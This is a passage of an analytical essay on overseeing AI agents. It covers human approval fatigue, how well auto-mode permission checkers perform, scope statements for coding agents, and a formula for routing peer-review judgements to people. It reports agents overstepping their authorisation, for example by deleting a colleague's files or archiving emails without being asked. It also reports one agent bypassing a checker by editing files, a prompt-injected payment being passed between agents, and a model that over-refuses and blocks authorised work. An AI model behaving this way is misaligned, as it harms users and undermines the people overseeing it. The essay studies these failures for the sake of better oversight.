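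The testers also got worse as the session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This decline is usually attributed to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests because they have approved so many. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to make the swap. If the choice wasn't random, some of the decline may reflect who the testers were, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, because testers missed about five in six even at the start.

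These numbers may not fully apply to developers at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and approving a destructive command in a disposable environment may even be reasonable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests, and 82.2% of the 107 who answered these questions said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A developer might also recognise the name of the company's customer database, which a hired tester couldn't. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Developers probably do better on their own projects, but to match the checker they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

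The checker's 89% should also be read alongside how often it blocks harmless actions, because software that blocked everything would score 100%. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the checker blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. But that earlier version also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, mostly because it misjudged whether the user had agreed. Clearly dangerous commands are easier to catch. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and its report doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

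The experiment shows that putting a prompt on the screen doesn't make people read carefully, even when it asks a short yes-or-no question. These testers decided on one action at a time, unlike the debt officer in New South Wales, who approved thousands of orders with one click, but this apparently didn't help much. The experiment doesn't show what a careful reader could catch.

### Careful with the code, less careful with the commands

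Developers' own accounts are only slightly more flattering. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. For at least one type, 64% did so often. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily take the same care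 when authorising its actions. This may be a mistake, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how readily they approve actions. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) did review several risky types of action more closely. All these findings are based on self-reports, and the people who approve actions fastest may be the least aware of it.

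### What a rejection rate can't show

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The experiment supports that conclusion, but the 97% figure is weak evidence for it because an approval rate doesn't show which requests people reject. If ten of every 1,000 requests would cause serious harm, a user who approves 97% rejects 30, and those 30 could include all ten harmful requests or none of them.

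Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts a task, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. They probably do, but users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which is also how they ask for a simpler design or a different button. Many rejections must therefore be ordinary changes of mind about what to build. The rate also varies between products. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports that engineers approved 82% of coding plans in HULA, an earlier system that required their approval.

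*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers working with agents, distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed a defect that the researchers had planted. Rejecting a request is behavioural oversight, and to learn whether it was effective, someone has to know which requests were bad. Anthropic could measure this in its experiment because it had planted the bad request.

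### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real work from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

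Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic hasn't published how often it flags sessions in each mode. If the system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged automatic ones would contain serious harm, so auto mode would come out slightly worse. This happens whenever the system flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. There is no particular reason to think it does, but the published figures don't rule it out.

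Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was still optional then. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions include more of the work in which an agent can delete a live database, so they would contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally safe. An opposite bias is also possible, because an agent that runs for hours without interruption has more chances to do damage in a single session.

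Users in Manual mode may not have approved many actions individually, either. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command, and another 43% whose rules allowed every program in a language such as Python. Those rules are nearly as broad, since a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere. The comparison is therefore between the checker and Manual mode as people had set it up, with many of the prompts switched off. That is a fair comparison for choosing a default setting, but it provides little evidence of how well people review the prompts they do see.

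### Rules, plans or single actions

A user can decide what an agent may do at three different times, and each time they are missing some information:

| When the user decides | Example | What the user doesn't know yet |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, as a rule | Never delete a whole folder | Which situations will come up |
| Once, for a plan | Add a recycle bin to this app | What the agent will really do |
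| Before each action | Run this command | Where the later steps will lead |

Rules look attractive because applying them doesn't tire the user. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested them on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group was asked to authorise each action. In another, an AI model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the user. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing things, deleting things and opening private information.

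The people who wrote rules stopped 40% of the actions that went beyond the tasks, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve every action and 54% in the group with the model. Only the difference between 40% and 60% was still reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision for later. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions. Every action involving private information was outside the assigned tasks, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks, but only ten of the 35 people chose it.

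Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and their approval authorised the call. Contradictions are a better sign of error. People in the rules group faced 56 requests for excessive actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Yan's study doesn't show how a checker that blocks actions by itself would compare, because the model in the second group sent all seven excessive actions back to the user.

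Developers seem to have the opposite problem, because many of their rules allow far too much. But they also hold firm views that would make good "never" rules. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of full administrator rights. In Claude Code, a rule that blocks an action applies in every mode. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use such rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, including one that deletes a folder and everything in it. Narrow prohibitions like these are probably the best use of advance rules, because the user doesn't have to predict much.

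A plan requires one decision per task instead of dozens and describes the work in words a person can follow, but users may still not read it carefully. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result or undo it later.

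Felder and colleagues then built a tool that directs the reviewer to particular parts of a plan: what is out of scope, what the agent has assumed and on what evidence, and how to tell whether each phase has succeeded. In a controlled study, 16 developers planned one new feature with this tool and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the tool, more of their comments concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, they reported more control, and they spent longer reviewing. The researchers didn't plant errors in the plans, so the study can't show whether the developers would have noticed a step that nobody had authorised. The reported control isn't strong evidence that they would have, because Yan's participants felt equally in control whether their method blocked a lot or a little.

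An older experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), did include flawed plans. In it, 248 people did six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, with an agent based on GPT-3.5. Three of the six plans had faults. Of the people who saw these plans but couldn't edit them, only 3% to 21% distrusted them, depending on the task and group. Letting people edit the plans slightly lowered the plans' average quality, because the edits improved one faulty plan but damaged good ones. Current agents write much better plans, and the faults concerned details of the task rather than the agent's authority, but people are probably still ready to trust a plausible plan.

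Reviewing a plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. In one task in that experiment, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent then often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who approved each step ended up with a correct result 22–23% of the time, against 3–6% for those who didn't. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 runs in which coding agents also frequently departed from their plans. So even after someone approves a plan, a person or program still has to check that each action stays within it.

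Prompts for single actions might work better if there were far fewer of them. In Yan's study, people asked to approve every action stopped 60% of the excessive ones, but seven of their 18 prompts were for excessive actions, and all the prompts described the action in plain language. A developer who answers hundreds of routine prompts sees a far smaller share of bad ones. Showing more detail is unlikely to make up for this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps.

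The checker could select which actions the user reviews. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the checker performs as it did in Anthropic's two tests, blocking 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. Nearly one in five blocked actions would then be dangerous, so a user who saw only those would have much more reason to read each one than a user who saw every action. Claude Code lists blocked actions for the user to inspect, but it normally lets the agent try another approach without waiting for the user's answer.

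Kunsman's habit of checking production work by hand makes sense for someone who reads each command. But leaving auto mode to do this also switches off the checker, and mistakes in production would do the most damage. In Anthropic's experiment, requiring approval from both the tester and the checker would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 143 for the testers alone.

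## Coding agents: what changes when the scope is written down

A permission checker has to work out what the user authorised, and users often don't say. A developer who tells an agent to delete old files may mean only their own files or everybody's. A scope statement is a written rule specifying which objects an agent may change in a task. The user sets the scope once, before the agent starts, and software checks every action against it. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

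### 128 vague requests

Each agent received 128 operations tasks from AmPermBench, a test whose requests are often deliberately unclear about which objects the user means. The tasks involved cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting services, and deleting branches and stored files. Each task has an answer key that lists the objects the agent may change.

Yang and colleagues recorded every action that an agent submitted to its permission checker. They labelled an action authorised if all the objects it named were in the answer key's set, and out of scope otherwise. The miss rate is the share of out-of-scope actions that the checker approves, and the false-block rate is the share of authorised actions that it blocks. For action i, let yᵢ be 1 if the action is out of scope and ŷᵢ be 1 if the checker blocks it, and let both be 0 otherwise. Then

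miss rate = Σ yᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) / Σ yᵢ

false-block rate = Σ (1 − yᵢ)ŷᵢ / Σ (1 − yᵢ).

Claude Code's agent proposed 24 out-of-scope actions, and its checker approved 13 of them (54%). The checker blocked 19 of 52 authorised actions (37%). Codex's checker approved 93% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 10% of authorised ones, while Qwen Code's approved 80% and blocked 31%. These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions.

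They do suggest that the checkers could hardly tell out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. A checker that blocked one action in five at random would also miss 80% of the out-of-scope actions, and it would block fewer authorised actions than Qwen Code's checker did. The rates at which the checker blocked out-of-scope and authorised actions did not differ by a statistically significant amount in any of the three products.

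The agents overstepped mostly when the request was vague. When the request named the object, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Qwen Code did so for 3% of requests. When the request gave only a range of ticket numbers and left out the word "my", Claude Code and Qwen Code each proposed one for 31% of requests, and Codex did for 75%.

### Deleting old files, with and without the rule

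Suppose Alex asks an agent to delete files left over from old experiments for a range of tickets in the team's task tracker. The agent finds some files that belong to a colleague and proposes deleting them too. The checker approves because nothing in the request excludes them. But according to the answer key, the agent may delete only Alex's files.

Yang and colleagues then added a scope statement to the request. It allowed the agent to delete only artifacts that were in the development environment, belonged to Alex and were part of a component called auth. Given the same command again, the checker blocked it.

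Looking up who owned the files would not have been enough for the checker to get this right, because ownership matters only if the request limits the agent to Alex's own files, and the original request didn't. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke only rules like this one, about the owner, environment or component. Those rules appeared neither in the request nor in the results of the agent's earlier commands.

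Calling all these approvals errors is therefore a little harsh, because anyone who took Alex's request literally would also have approved the command. But a careful colleague might have asked Alex before deleting someone else's work, so the missing rule wasn't impossible to guess.

Yang and colleagues resubmitted all the recorded actions from the operations tasks to the same checkers, first with the original requests and then with scope statements:

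| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions | 24 | 84 | 35 |
| Miss rate, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Miss rate, with scope statement | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| False-block rate, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| False-block rate, with scope statement | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The original miss rates differ slightly from those in the live runs because the checkers don't always repeat their decisions. On three occasions, Claude Code's checker reviewed the same 24 actions and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. The improvement is much larger than this variation, except perhaps for Codex's false blocks, where the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

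The two error rates rarely fall together, because a stricter checker normally blocks more good actions as well as more bad ones. A scope statement helps the checker distinguish between them.

The agents also read the scope statements, and this may matter more than what the checkers did. When the three agents redid the 128 tasks with scope statements, none proposed an action labelled out of scope in any of the 384 runs. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended exactly as the answer key required rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code still left many tasks incomplete, often after the system blocked it from writing to its memory files.

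### Why stronger models and more context didn't fix it

Stronger models did not make better checkers in tests by Yang and colleagues, who sent the original requests to a stronger model from each product's own vendor. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but this was because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests for a detailed second check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of banking and Slack tasks, the same change raised the number of authorised actions Claude Code blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

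More information about the objects didn't reliably help either. Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same checking procedure and pooled the results. The models missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions when they saw only the request and the agent's commands. They missed 62% when they could also read the output of earlier commands, and 59% when they could see each object's current owner and status as well. With the extra information, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%. The false-block rate, however, fell from 25% to 16%.

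Both results make sense if the checkers lacked a rule rather than intelligence or facts. Even a highly intelligent checker who knows who owns every file can't tell whether Alex meant to include a colleague's files.

Command output and current attributes became very useful once the models doing the checking had scope statements. Scope statements alone cut the pooled miss rate from 58% to 9%, adding command output cut it to 2%, and adding the current attributes cut it to 1%. These facts helped most with job cancellations, because a cancellation command may contain only the job's identifier. With a scope statement but no output, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, about as many as with no statement. With the output, which showed whose job it was, they missed 4%.

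This suggests that the user should supply the rule, which only they know, and software should look up the facts. The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read command output, but a separate lookup of each object's owner might give them the facts without exposing them to planted instructions.

### An action can be harmless and still out of scope

Codex's checker made a different kind of mistake. It rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is, then decides whether to approve it. In one of the two tests with scope statements, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. For 15 of those 16, its written reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

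The checker answered the scope question correctly but then gave more weight to a consideration closer to the action's merits. That may be sensible when it is merely unclear whether an action is authorised. But if Alex has written that the agent may delete only Alex's files, it shouldn't delete a colleague's just because a backup exists. A checker's designer has to decide whether a scope statement is a limit or one consideration among several.

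### Statements taken from the answer key

Yang and colleagues wrote their scope statements from the answer key, so the statements included every restriction that mattered. The results show what checkers can do with complete and correct rules. The study didn't test partial or wrong rules, so we can't tell from it how checkers would do with the rules a busy developer would write.

If Alex mentions the development environment but forgets ownership, the checker will probably still approve the deletion of the colleague's files. Yang and colleagues cite another experiment in which researchers clarified only what the environment terms meant, and agents still changed the wrong objects in 40–49% of the runs in which they changed anything.

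*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) provides somewhat more encouraging evidence about rules that nobody copied from the answers. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is developing a product that checks agents' actions against general rules, such as "permanently deletes data". AI models wrote examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, without seeing the 2,643 test actions or their labels. With these examples, all 23 models that Beno compared caught more hazards. Jev 1.14's catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of 252 harmless actions it needlessly interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

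The examples weren't entirely independent of the labels, since the AI models that wrote them had the labellers' rulebook. They also describe kinds of action that are risky in any project, which are easier to specify in advance than whose artifacts Alex wants to delete today. Still, they suggest that stating where a rule stops applying is useful even when the rule is short.

### The same tasks seven months earlier

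*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an April test of Claude Code's auto mode with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test used the paper's own benchmark, AmPermBench, whose 128 requests cover every combination of four kinds of task, four levels of vagueness, four sizes of target and two levels of risk. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 out-of-scope changes that the agent tried to make, a miss rate of 81%.

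This was partly because the agent often bypassed the checker by accident. When it couldn't find the command for deleting an artifact, it instead edited the file that listed the artifacts. Auto mode lets agents edit files in the project folder without a check, on the theory that developers can review and undo such edits later. Among the actions the checker reviewed, the miss rate was 70%.

That 70% is the better figure to compare with the 54% from Yang and colleagues' live runs, which counted only actions submitted to a checker. The 54% comes from 24 actions, and the agent's model had also changed, so the difference isn't good evidence that Claude Code improved. Neither figure describes ordinary work, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed forbidden objects next to permitted ones.

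The file edits are a reason to give a scope statement to the agent as well as the checker. If an action never reaches the checker, the checker can't enforce the rule, but an agent that was given the rule may still avoid the action. None of the 384 reruns ended with an out-of-scope change, by file edit or otherwise.

Ji and colleagues call their labels objective because the labels follow mechanically from each request. That is true for most requests that name a single job, but less so for the vaguest ones, which ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" in a ticket range without saying "my". The answer key still marks as off limits a job for one of those tickets that apparently belongs to someone else. The finding that 132 actions broke unstated rules depends largely on this answer key.

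An AI judge, Claude Opus, applied the labels in that study. A person checked 50 of them and agreed with 44. Three of the six disagreements concerned edits with no clear target, where the right answer was uncertain. In the other three, the agent had changed a permitted object by editing a file instead of using the proper command, and the person and the judge disagreed about whether that made the change unsafe. Reversing all six labels would barely have changed the overall miss rate, but the disagreements about method show that a list of permitted objects doesn't specify how an agent may change them.

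### Overstepping in everyday tasks

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often agents overstep in a wider range of work, with no permission checker to stop them. In one example, Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes a few messages. Nothing important is lost, and many safety tests would count this as a success. The paper counts it as a failure because Emily asked only for suggestions.

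The study collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and healthcare. Each task had an authorisation contract with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the specific actions the user did not authorise. The agent saw only the instruction. Every task was run with four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, 6,864 runs in all. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3.

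More reasoning made almost no difference here either; the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as an inconvenient procedure or a vague instruction (23.5%), than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Perhaps developers have trained models harder against attacks than against misplaced helpfulness.

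The contract lists forbidden actions, whereas a scope statement describes what is allowed. An agent that took an unauthorised action not on the list would still pass the test, so the true rate of overstepping in these runs may be higher than measured.

A person who labelled 100 of the runs agreed with the AI judge on 97. In one disputed case, a user asked an AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The person thought this went beyond the instruction, while the AI judge considered it harmless context that the contract didn't forbid. They differed only on what "the dates" covered. Most written statements of scope won't prevent disputes like this, because nobody lists every detail that a recipient should not receive.

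How often agents overstep also depends heavily on how researchers design the test. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave five combinations of agents and models harmless but incomplete instructions for operations work, and 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. None of these studies can establish how often agents overstep in everyday work at a typical company.

### Should the agent ask?

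An agent unsure of the scope can ask the user. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents consulted the user before finishing in about a third of the runs. They took a forbidden action in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of work.

Agents that stop to ask may also be more careful in other ways, so asking may not have caused the difference. The user was an AI model that had the contract, always replied, and followed instructions to refuse the forbidden actions. A real user may be unavailable or may approve a request without thinking. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real people before anyone treats asking as the cause.

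Asking also requires the agent to recognise when a decision belongs to someone else. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests this with 600 scenarios derived from aviation accident reports, emergency management records and similar sources. In each scenario, a supervisor or colleague makes a request, and the model has to cooperate, refuse or escalate the decision to a higher authority. Every request comes in four versions, three of which add urgency, authority or peer pressure, for a total of 2,400 cases.

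The eight models tested chose the right answer in 59% of cases on average, where guessing would get about 33%. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 73%. The models wrongly escalated only 3.79% of the cases where they should have cooperated or refused. But the two models that never made this mistake were right in just 41% and 44% of all cases, so a low rate of wrong escalation may only mean that a model rarely escalates.

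Sheshanarayana and Magar also tried dividing the judgement among three specialist agents, which looked for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight, before another agent made the final decision. Wrongful escalation rose to 28.27% and accuracy fell to 55%, probably because each specialist was looking for a reason not to simply cooperate. Such a system would send people many unnecessary questions, and the evidence on permission prompts suggests that they would soon stop reading carefully.

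The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better. Labelling a response as escalation is also partly a matter of judgement, since someone can refuse a request and report it at the same time, and the labels record only the main response.

### A record that a reviewer can read

If a user settles the scope, someone should be able to find out later what they decided. This is hard when an agent hands parts of a task to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how the limits of what a user authorised can get lost between agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The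 payment service receives a valid credential and pays, with no way to tell that the user never authorised any payment.

Ordinary credentials don't prevent this because they are too general. A permission called "files.read", for instance, lets an agent read files but doesn't specify for which task, which files or until when. Surapani and colleagues propose attaching what they call an authorisation envelope to the task. It sets out the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the period of validity and how far the agent may pass the authority on. They also want records to identify the person who gave the authority and the organisation that runs the agent. For Alex's clean-up, such a record might look like this:

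| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authority given by | Alex |
| Organisation running the agent | Alex's employer |
| Operations | List and delete |
| Objects | Artifacts for tickets 4800–4899 in the development environment that belong to Alex and to auth |
| Recipients | None |
| Valid until | The task ends, or 18:00 today |
| Passing authority on | Other agents may list artifacts but not delete them |

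The last line narrows the authority at each step, so an agent that only needs to find files never gets permission to delete them. In the invoice example, a record that allowed only reading would have let the payment service refuse.

A reviewer can quickly read this record and compare it with what the agent did. It is a much better basis for a jurisdictional check than a list of several hundred commands, though the reviewer still needs a trustworthy source for who owns each artifact. Software can also enforce most of the record's lines before an action runs. According to Surapani and colleagues, the difficulty is turning a request in ordinary language into such a record. They describe the existing technical proposals as early, so the record is a reasonable design but not yet tested.

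They also criticise prompts that just ask "Allow this action?". They want a prompt to show the exact operation, the data involved, the scope the user granted and which earlier sources influenced the request. The user could then approve the action once, edit it, narrow the scope or refuse. Since people approve nearly all ordinary prompts, a system would have to reserve these detailed ones for a few important decisions.

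### What a good statement costs to write

No study appears to have measured how long people take to write a scope statement or how good their statements are. Yang and colleagues say that obtaining and maintaining such rules needs separate research, and Surapani and colleagues list the effort of writing rules among the things future evaluations should report.

The closest evidence comes from Yan, whose participants supervised a simulated assistant. Those who set four general rules in advance took 129 seconds in total, including the time to set the rules. Those who approved every action took 142 seconds, and the difference could easily be chance. But participants set each rule by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never", which is far easier than describing which files an agent may delete.

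General rules also fitted people's wishes badly. Before setting the rules, participants said how they wanted the assistant to handle two examples in each category, such as two ways of spending money. In 66 of 140 cases, they gave different answers for the two examples. More specific rules would fit better but take longer to write. Some "never" rules were also too strict, blocking 11 actions that the participants' own tasks required.

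How much time a written statement saves depends greatly on how often people can reuse it. Yang and colleagues needed only eight statements for all 128 tasks. If each took five minutes to write, which is a guess, that would be 40 minutes, or about 19 seconds per task. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt when they approved every action, so a five-minute statement would save time once it replaced about 38 prompts. For a job that Alex does once a year, deleting the files by hand might be quicker. Reused statements also go out of date, for instance when Alex moves to another team.

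Typing the ownership rule may take less effort than realising it is needed. Alex has to realise that colleagues have artifacts under the same tickets, and someone who had would probably have written "my artifacts" in the first place. The agent can more easily find this out, because it can list the files before it deletes any. It could then tell Alex that the range contains 14 of Alex's files and six of a colleague's, and ask whether to delete only Alex's. The question takes a few seconds to answer and gives Alex the fact needed to decide. Alex might still click "all" out of habit, but a question that comes once per task and names a colleague is harder to ignore than the fortieth request to run a command.

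Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving developers the 128 requests and a description of the shared system, but not the answer key, and timing them as they write scope statements or answer one question from the agent. Running the same checkers with those statements would show how much of the fall in misses remains.

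## Peer review: a formula for choosing which parts go to a person

A scope statement tells a checker how far an agent's authority extends, but it doesn't help much with decisions that consist almost entirely of judgement, such as peer review. Before a scientific conference accepts a paper, a few experts read it, comment on its strengths and weaknesses, and give it a score. The organisers could have AI assess every aspect of the paper and ask the experts about only some of them. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stanford University, derives a formula for choosing which aspects to ask the experts about.

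### Where the formula comes from

Tan and colleagues divide a decision into factors, which are sub-questions with their own scores, such as a paper's originality or clarity. An AI model scores every factor, and a person scores only a few. A statistical model fitted to past cases combines these scores to predict the outcome, which for a paper is the average overall score from its reviewers. The best factors to ask a person about are those where the person's scores most reduce the average squared error of this prediction.

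In the simplest version, which assumes that scores add up linearly, the value of asking about one factor follows in four steps:

1. The AI's scores already give some idea of what the person will say. Suppose they suggest that a reviewer will give a paper 0.6 for originality, and she gives it 0.8. The difference of 0.2 is the only news in her answer.
2. The factor's weight, β, is how much the predicted outcome changes for each unit of news. With a weight of 2, her answer raises the predicted overall score by 0.4.
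3. Over many papers, the news averages zero and has some variance, v. Multiplying the news by β multiplies its variance by β², so her answers move the prediction with a variance of β²v.
4. By construction, the news is uncorrelated with the AI's scores. The person therefore explains variation in the outcome that the AI's scores didn't, and the average squared error falls by exactly that amount.

So

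value of asking about a factor = β² × v.

If a factor has a weight of 2 and a variance of 0.04, asking about it is worth 2² × 0.04 = 0.16. A second factor with a weight of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 is worth 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.0625. If the average squared error is 0.50 with the AI's scores alone, asking about the first factor reduces it to 0.34, and asking about the second reduces it only to about 0.44. People's answers on the second factor are much harder to predict, but asking about it helps less because its weight is lower. A high weight isn't enough by itself either, since a third factor with a weight of 3 and a variance of 0.01 would be worth only 0.09.

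Because of the variance term, a constant AI error is no reason to ask a person. If the AI always scores clarity 0.3 too high but otherwise agrees with people, the statistical model can just subtract 0.3. People are much more useful where the AI gives nearly every paper the same score but reviewers' scores vary.

The value of a set of factors isn't the sum of their individual values, because a reviewer who finds a paper unoriginal will often find it insignificant too. The full formula therefore compares sets of factors. Ten factors make 120 sets of three, which a computer can easily compare.

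### Three aspects out of ten

Tan and colleagues tested the formula on 3,408 papers submitted to the 2019 and 2021 editions of ICLR, an AI conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. They divided reviewing into ten aspects:

- whether evidence supports the claims
- originality
- significance
- experimental design
- clarity
- reproducibility
- related work
- limitations
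- ethics and societal impact
- potential for future work.

Three inexpensive AI models scored every aspect of the papers. The researchers fitted the statistical model on 80% of the papers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

Asking an AI for a verdict worked badly. GPT-5-mini's overall scores were off by about 1.87 points on a ten-point scale, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. Its scores for the separate aspects were more useful once the statistical model had learned how they related to reviewers' scores. The table gives the average error in points, using the better of the linear models that the researchers tried:

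| What people scored | With GPT-5-mini | With GPT-4.1 | With Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.711 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Three aspects, chosen by the formula | 0.475 | 0.467 | 0.510 |
| Three aspects, chosen by weight alone | 0.564 | 0.607 | 0.682 |
| Three aspects, chosen by expected disagreement | 0.545 | 0.561 | 0.555 |
| Three aspects, chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.557 | 0.632 |
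| All ten aspects, without the AI's scores | 0.481 | 0.466 | 0.497 |

The formula selected the same three aspects for every paper: whether evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. Predictions made with human scores for only these three were about as good as those made with human scores for all ten. With GPT-5-mini, they were slightly better, which is possible because the predictions also used the AI's scores.

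Choosing the aspects with the largest weights was worse than choosing at random. The weight measures how much a surprising answer would change the prediction, but not how often an answer is surprising. An aspect that reviewers hardly ever comment on can have a large weight even though asking about it almost never adds anything.

The disagreement rule selected questions about the aspects where the AI's score would probably differ most from a person's. This can select questions about a constant bias that the statistical model has already corrected. The rule also doesn't account for whether settling the disagreement would change the outcome. For example, a reviewer and an AI may disagree strongly about a paper's potential for future work, even if that has little to do with its overall score.

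The formula always chose the same three aspects, so an editor with a fixed list of them would have done equally well. Tan and colleagues tested a fixed list like this, and the formula never did significantly better. For theory papers, a version that accounted for paper type tended to choose significance before originality with two of the AI models, but this didn't reliably improve on the fixed list. In a simulation where the AI missed a different factor in each of three types of case, choosing separately for each case beat the best fixed list. A conference might therefore use the formula once to write its list, and again when it changes its AI model.

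All three of the chosen aspects concern the merits, so the result doesn't fit the proposal to give people the jurisdictional questions. But it isn't strong evidence against the proposal, because hardly any of the ten aspects resembles a precondition. Nobody scored whether the authors had met the deadline or had already published the paper elsewhere.

### How much the result depends on the reviews

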